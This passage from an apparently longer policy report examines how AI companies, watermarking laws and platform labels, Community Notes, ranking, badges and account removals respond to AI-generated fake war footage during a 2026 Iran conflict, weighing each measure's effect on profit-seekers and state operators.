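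Google first pointed out that the images carried SynthID and that its policies forbid misinformation. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) reports that Google also stressed that the images did not appear in the version of Google Earth other people see. Neither point answered the main objection, that screenshots would circulate looking as if they came from a source fact-checkers rely on. Google withdrew the feature on 31 July, citing screenshots that seemed to break its rules, and said it would work on stronger safeguards.

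The withdrawal was quick and cheap, and it protected Google Earth's credibility. It did much less to limit the supply of fake satellite images. The generator behind the feature, Nano Banana 2, remained available elsewhere, and whoever altered the Bahrain picture in March had done so without using the Google Earth feature.

Companies can ban individual users instead of removing a feature. OpenAI has banned Russian, Iranian and Chinese influence operators, but a banned operator can switch to another company's model. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that Russian-linked operators were using the Chinese model DeepSeek. A ban is perhaps most useful for what the company learns and publishes about the operation beforehand.

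Banning people who fake war footage for money is harder, because the AI company sees the request but not the post that presents the result as news, so it needs someone to send it the clip. A platform that finds a watermark on a viral fake could ask the company to search its records, much as Meta's tip led OpenAI to a Russian operation in Africa. If the clip was made through another company's app, the AI company may know only which app it was. Wu and colleagues note that xAI has introduced an identifier for individual requests to trace abuse, which should make it easier to block one user without cutting off the whole app.

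### Laws that require marking

Companies marked their output voluntarily at first. Several governments now require it.

| Jurisdiction | Start date | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1 September 2025 | AI services and platforms must apply visible and hidden labels |
| India | 20 February 2026 | Services that create synthetic media must label it visibly and embed lasting metadata where feasible |
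| European Union | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by systems already on the market | Providers must make AI output detectable by machine |
| California | 2 August 2026, as amended in 2025 | Providers with over a million monthly users must embed hidden marks and offer a free detector |

The EU's duty comes from Article 50 of its AI Act and covers synthetic text as well as pictures, sound and video. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes OpenAI's phased response. Google announced in July that it was signing a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Article 50 also requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it, unless the use is personal and non-professional. Someone who posts fakes for income would probably not qualify for that exception, but European regulators have little practical power over an anonymous creator in Lahore. The Act also exempts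 AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The laws could help by covering companies that had not adopted marks that others can read. Most existing generators in the EU had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so no published count of war fakes could yet reflect the change. From January 2027, California's amended law also requires large platforms to look for provenance data, which addresses the failure in the Bahrain case more directly than any rule for AI companies.

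An AI label alone does not determine whether a post is deceptive. Wu and colleagues report that Chinese authorities detained the publisher of an AI-generated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing even though the post was labeled as AI.

### Effect on each kind of actor

Casual money-seekers are the easiest to reach because they depend on cheap consumer tools that somebody else runs. Watermarks could also strengthen X's payment rule. A small account has little to lose under that rule, so X might have to catch more than half of the account's fakes to deter it. Published Community Notes covered only 22 percent of the posts in Mantzarlis's sample. Automatic watermark checks could catch more than half only if most fakes came from tools whose watermarks X can read.

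Some creators would then switch to another generator, at little cost. Alibaba's, for example, was already cheaper than Google's in late 2025. Others would go back to old footage, which is free and carries no AI mark. Creators who follow a tutorial for one particular app are less likely to do either, and people who copy clips would pass on any marks that survive. The benefit would probably be largest among people who put the least effort into their fakes, who may well be the majority.

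A government with technical staff can avoid all of these measures by running an openly released model on its own computers. Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 can edit pictures using up to ten reference images. Wu and colleagues point out that local use avoids the moderation applied by hosted services. The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it. The EU's marking requirement also covers open models, but anyone who runs a copy privately controls what happens to its output.

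Not every state actor avoids the safeguards in consumer AI generators. Detection software linked some of the Russian flag videos to Sora and Seedance, which profit-seekers also use. An officer who quickly needs proof of an advance may not have access to a ministry's private model. Refusals could therefore block fakes like these, and watermarks could expose them, even though the army behind them has the means to avoid both.

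## Labels, notes, ranking and removal on platforms

A watermark added by an AI generator helps viewers only if the platform detects it and labels the clip. Platforms can also display corrections, recommend the clip to fewer people or remove it, all without knowing who made it or why.

### AI labels

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested how often platforms label AI content under easy conditions. In September 2026 they used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen carried machine-readable markers identifying them as AI-made. The researchers posted them on four platforms, and a day later the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 percent. They also collected 10,722 posts, mostly by searching for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and checked how many had a label.

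| Platform | Test uploads labelled | Posts on risky topics with an AI label | Do creators have to label realistic AI content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 19% | Yes, but not images |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 11% | Yes |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 5% | Yes |
| X | 7 of 17 | 1% | No, apart from the payment rule on war videos |

X labelled every file from Grok, Google, OpenAI and Runway, and none from the other six tools, so anyone who wants to avoid a label on X can use Kling AI or CapCut instead. TikTok labelled neither of the two OpenAI files.

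Fakes found on the platforms were labeled less often than the test files. The researchers examined 500 of the collected posts by hand, and the fakes they found included invented war footage. Of the 43 realistic fakes on risky topics, 14 (33 percent) had a label, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 48 percent. Many fakes probably lose their identifying marks before they reach a platform, and platforms remove more. They stripped most of the marks from the test files, apart from those that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers can read, so a clip downloaded from one app and posted on another may arrive with little to identify it.

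Labelling has improved. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) concluded that most AI imagery on TikTok and Instagram had no proper label. Stanusch and colleagues estimated that TikTok had labelled only 1.38 percent of the AI posts they tracked in 2025, and that creators supplied nearly all the other labels. In the 2026 audit, creators supplied only about 40 percent of the labels on TikTok and Instagram. But 40 percent of Instagram's labels appeared only in the post's description, which many viewers never open.

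A label is useful only if it improves viewers' judgment, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU 24 simulated news posts. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half the claims in each set were true. Some participants saw no labels, and others saw labels on the AI images, with deliberate labeling mistakes for one group. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9 percent of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1 percent when it was not.

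The labels also made people less willing to believe true claims illustrated with AI images and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. People seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as a sign that it was true. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

The second effect matters most in war, because most misleading war pictures are real photographs of something else. If 1,000 misleading images had the same mix that Chrysidis and colleagues found in X's Community Notes, 163 would be AI-generated and 602 miscaptioned. Labelling all 163 would help a viewer reject four or five more, assuming a gain of 2.8 percentage points. That gain would be cancelled if accuracy on the miscaptioned images fell by about three-quarters of a percentage point. The loss in the experiment was about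 as statistically clear as the gain, so it was probably of a similar size. Labels could therefore leave viewers of war posts slightly worse off. However, the participants knew they were looking for false claims, and people who are just scrolling may react differently.

*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) tested labels on posts about the Iran war, using a mock social network where creators could explain how and why they had used AI. Fifteen viewers looked at nine posts, some with AI images and some with genuine ones. Their credibility ratings averaged 1.5 out of 5 for a fully AI-generated example, 2.3 for a partly generated one and 4.3 for a genuine one. The images also differed in content, so the gap can't be attributed to the labels alone. In 26 of 135 ratings, viewers were comfortable with the disclosure but still distrusted the image, which is how a good label should work. Only nine of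 the 15 had recognised an AI satellite image in a test beforehand.

Fifteen creators in the same study filled in the disclosure forms and made mistakes even though they had no reason to deceive. Nine attached a source image to a radar-strike picture that had no known source, and one described edits to still images as "audio cleanup". A platform that relies on creators' own descriptions will therefore publish some that are wrong.

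Labels change what people think of a picture more than they change people's opinions on the issue. In a survey experiment with British adults, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labelling content as AI-made lowered its perceived accuracy but had no significant effect on support for the policy it described. Someone who learns that a picture of Tel Aviv burning is AI-generated may still believe that Iran is winning. A labelled fake can still spread, as the BRICS4CLICKS video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv did.

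Automatic labels mostly depend on marks that AI generators add to their output, so they miss fakes from careful operators, including states that run their own models. These unlabelled fakes may then look more trustworthy to viewers who have come to expect labels.

### Community Notes

A contributor to Community Notes writes a correction, and X holds it back while other contributors rate it. X does not simply count the votes. The core of its published algorithm predicts each rating as

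rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

where μ is the average rating, i(u) is how generous rater u tends to be, and f(u) and f(n) are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The remaining term, i(n), is how helpful people find the note after the algorithm has allowed for their viewpoints. X shows the note to everyone only if i(n) is high enough. If only Iran's supporters like a note, the algorithm attributes their ratings to shared views, i(n) stays low and the note stays hidden.

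This makes it hard for one side to use notes against the other, but it also keeps most notes from appearing. Chrysidis and colleagues cite research that found that only about 11.5 percent of proposed notes are ever published, and that a tenth of contributors write 58 percent of them. AI videos do better than most. Raters reached a verdict on at least one note for 36.2 percent of them, perhaps because people who disagree about a war can still agree on visible errors, such as a soldier with six fingers. But X does not show notes rated "Not Helpful". About 81 percent of the notes on AI videos were rated helpful, so a note probably appeared on only about 29 percent of the videos.

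Notes also arrive late. The median time between when an AI video was posted and when someone wrote its first note was 11.3 hours, about two hours longer than for miscaptioned videos. Viewers had to wait even longer, until X showed the note.

The research that Chrysidis and colleagues cite disagrees about whether notes reduce sharing. In X's own tests during the pilot, people who saw a note were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost the post. A later study, after X had introduced notes everywhere, found no significant reduction in engagement. Both results can be right, because the pilot measured the reaction of people who saw a note, and many people see a post before it has one. How much this matters depends on how quickly the post's audience arrives. If half of the remaining views come in every h hours, the share of the audience that has seen the post after t hours is

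1 − 2^(−t/h)

| Half of remaining views arrive every | Audience reached after 11.3 hours | Fall in total likes and reposts if a note appears then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 93% | 2% |
| 6 hours | 73% | 7–9% |
| 12 hours | 48% | 13–18% |

The half-lives are assumptions, and the table is also based on the optimistic assumption that X shows the note as soon as someone writes it. If a note appears on only 29 percent of AI videos, the middle row implies a fall of 2 to 3 percent in likes and reposts across all AI videos. A study of the whole platform could easily miss an effect that small. Notes on the video itself could do better, because X can also show them under other posts with the same clip. When hundreds of accounts copy one fake, the later copies may then carry a correction from the start.

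Some notes may also be wrong. Contributors increasingly cite AI chatbots as evidence, and in notes on videos they mention Grok more than any other chatbot. Grok has repeatedly mistaken real war footage for AI and fakes for real footage. Raters can reject a note that relies on Grok, but they may have asked it too.

The same notes system applies to posts by embassies, volunteers and spammers. But a note rated helpful also stops a post from earning money, which would matter only to a profit-seeker.

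### Ranking and paid badges

Ranking determines how many people see a fake, whereas a note corrects people who have already seen it. ISD's analysts found posts by both pro-Iran networks in their "For You" feeds and received browser alerts about BRICS4CLICKS posts. That network drew more than 63 million views on its best day, although its accounts had fewer than a million followers in total.

X could have limited this reach without deciding whether the operators wanted money or worked for Iran. Every sign ISD used, including the new names, the recent badges and the reposting within each network, was in X's own records. Lowering the ranking of accounts with that combination of signs would have affected spammers and governments alike. It would also have taken much less work than checking posts, since BRICS4CLICKS alone published about 900 a day from 23 accounts.

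The timing of a platform's response matters more than its strength. Suppose half of a fake's remaining views arrive every six hours, all through recommendations, whatever the poster's motive. If X halved its recommendations of the post after two hours, about 21 percent of the audience would already have seen it, and total views would fall by about 40 percent. If X waited 11.3 hours, when the typical first note is written, total views would fall by only about 14 percent.

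No published study has measured what happens to war fakes when a platform lowers their ranking. The effect of withdrawing badges is equally uncertain.

Badges also affect how readers see a post, because a blue tick suggests that somebody has checked who owns the account. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for this design. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* explains that the Commission considered the tick deceptive because users could buy verified status without any meaningful identity check.

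eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* reports that X had 60 working days to explain how it would end the deception. That period ended at about the time the war began, as the networks were buying their badges. By July, X was describing badge holders as "premium" rather than "verified", according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). The new word is more honest, but it helps only users who notice it.

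Checking identities before selling badges would do more, and the effect would depend on who runs the account. Creators who collect X's payments already have to prove who they are, so a check would barely affect them. The Revolutionary Guard would find it harder to get badges for its fake Scottish accounts, although a government could find real people to lend their names. The check would be hardest to pass for someone using 31 hacked accounts.

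### Crisis duties in EU law

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, also focuses on risks rather than on who causes them. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their services create for public security, elections and public debate. The Act lists clear labels on realistic fakes as one measure, but Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that it does not make any particular measure compulsory.

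Article 36 of the Act sets out a separate procedure for emergencies. If extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU, the Commission can, on the recommendation of a board of national regulators, order the largest platforms to act for up to three months at first. Fakes of a burning Tel Aviv would not clearly meet that test, because the threat has to be to the EU. The Commission has also relied on persuasion. In August 2026 its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Meta and TikTok to act more effectively against disinformation in crises, as *EK pozvala društvene mreže na borbu protiv dezinformacija* (2026) reports. The Commission is also preparing a protocol for major incidents, according to eucrim. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) described the Act's crisis response in September as "patchy".

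Regulators lack the data to judge how well platforms moderate synthetic media. Platforms must report their moderation decisions to a public database, but it has no category for labels. Of the four platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues studied, only Instagram's reports on synthetic media allow a useful breakdown. More than 99.9 percent of the decisions in those reports were to remove a post or show it to fewer people.

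X's data may become easier to study. Under the plan described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has until January 2027 to give eligible researchers free access to public data and drop its contractual ban on collecting that data automatically. The national regulators' board considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of the proposed audit, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points. Researchers could then compare how war fakes spread with and without notes or badges, instead of relying on X's own claims.

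### Removing accounts

Platforms remove a small share of realistic fakes. When Rijsbosch and colleagues checked their 75 fakes two to four weeks later, one had disappeared from Instagram, three from TikTok, and none from X or YouTube. Removing a whole account takes down more posts, but often happens after people have already seen them. Stanusch and colleagues tracked a TikTok account, "realscarytok", that posted false news made with AI and collected more than 85 million views. It disappeared in October 2025, probably because TikTok had removed it, but its owner had at least two other accounts.

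Accounts that disappear can return quickly. Another TikTok account in the same study, which posted AI videos of explosions and disasters, was still up on 23 September and gone by 6 October. By 11 October, at most 18 days after it disappeared, what looked like the same account was posting under a new name. The owner, rather than TikTok, may have deleted the account and then returned under the new name, but a ban would have been just as easy to get around.

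X had removed many of the accounts in both pro-Iran networks by mid-April, but ISD could not tell whether X knew they were connected. New accounts joined the networks as others disappeared, and the remaining accounts changed their names. Removing accounts one at a time works poorly against a network because the remaining members can promote a replacement on its first day. If X had linked the accounts through their logins, it could have removed them together.

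The effect of removing an account also depends on how a network's views are spread across its accounts. "Times of Iran News" drew about 40 percent of Verified4War's views, or nearly 150 million in a month, so its removal should have sharply reduced that network's reach. In BRICS4CLICKS, 16 of the 23 accounts had at least one post with more than a million views, so losing any one of them would matter much less. ISD's data stop too early to show whether either network recovered.

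Removal probably sets back some state operations more than spammers. The Revolutionary Guard's X accounts posing as Scots and Texans had published about 1,260 posts each, which would take four months to replace at ten a day. An operator of fake protest accounts on TikTok said that a new one could reach 50,000 followers in three or four days. But Iran had already made its fake personas much less valuable by switching them to war propaganda, and bans do not prevent a state from trying again. A volunteer with one personal account has the most to lose, because it may hold years of friends and posts.

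### Errors, war reporting and political pressure

Measures that ignore motive can also harm people who have done nothing wrong, most obviously through errors. The automatic detector in LeeYouk's network wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of the real images in a test, and even that rate would produce many false alarms in a feed where most pictures are real. Wrongly labeling a genuine photograph of a bombed school helps people who want to deny the bombing, and wrongly removing it destroys evidence. Mohamed found that doubt can spread without any labels in Sudan, but a platform's label would make that doubt look official.

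Mistakes do less damage when people can reverse them. YouTube lets creators remove labels that its internal detection system has added, but not labels based on stronger evidence, such as a mark from the AI generator. Platforms could apply the same distinction to ranking and removal, slowing a clip's spread for a few hours on weak evidence and removing it only on strong evidence.

Even a short delay can suppress war reporting. On the first day of the June 2025 war, people in Tehran posted genuine footage of explosions that nobody else had. Rules that delayed posts from new accounts, or from accounts whose stated location did not match their connection, would have held back many of these posts, because Iran blocks X and its users need VPNs. Platforms can more safely act on signs of coordination, since a witness to an air raid has no reason to rename an account several times or to repost the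 same twenty accounts all day. Activists who campaign together would still be at risk, as the Quaker and Ahmadiyya groups in the study of the Gaza war show.

Governments could also use these measures against footage they dislike. A platform that removed whatever governments called fake would help states such as Iran discredit evidence of their abuses. Demands that platforms act against "foreign agents" are especially easy to abuse because outsiders can rarely check the claim. A published rule about renamed accounts or coordinated reposts is harder for officials to abuse because the platform can show whether an account broke it.

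The US has also put pressure on the EU over its enforcement against platforms. Trump called the European fine on X censorship, and a few weeks later the US State Department announced sanctions on five people, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. In September the US Justice Department asked to support X's case for annulling the fine, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026), and accused the Commission of regulatory overreach. The Commission says it will defend the fine in court. The EU has continued to pursue other platforms, and by November the Commission had issued preliminary findings against TikTok's "For You" feed, EU DisinfoLab reported.
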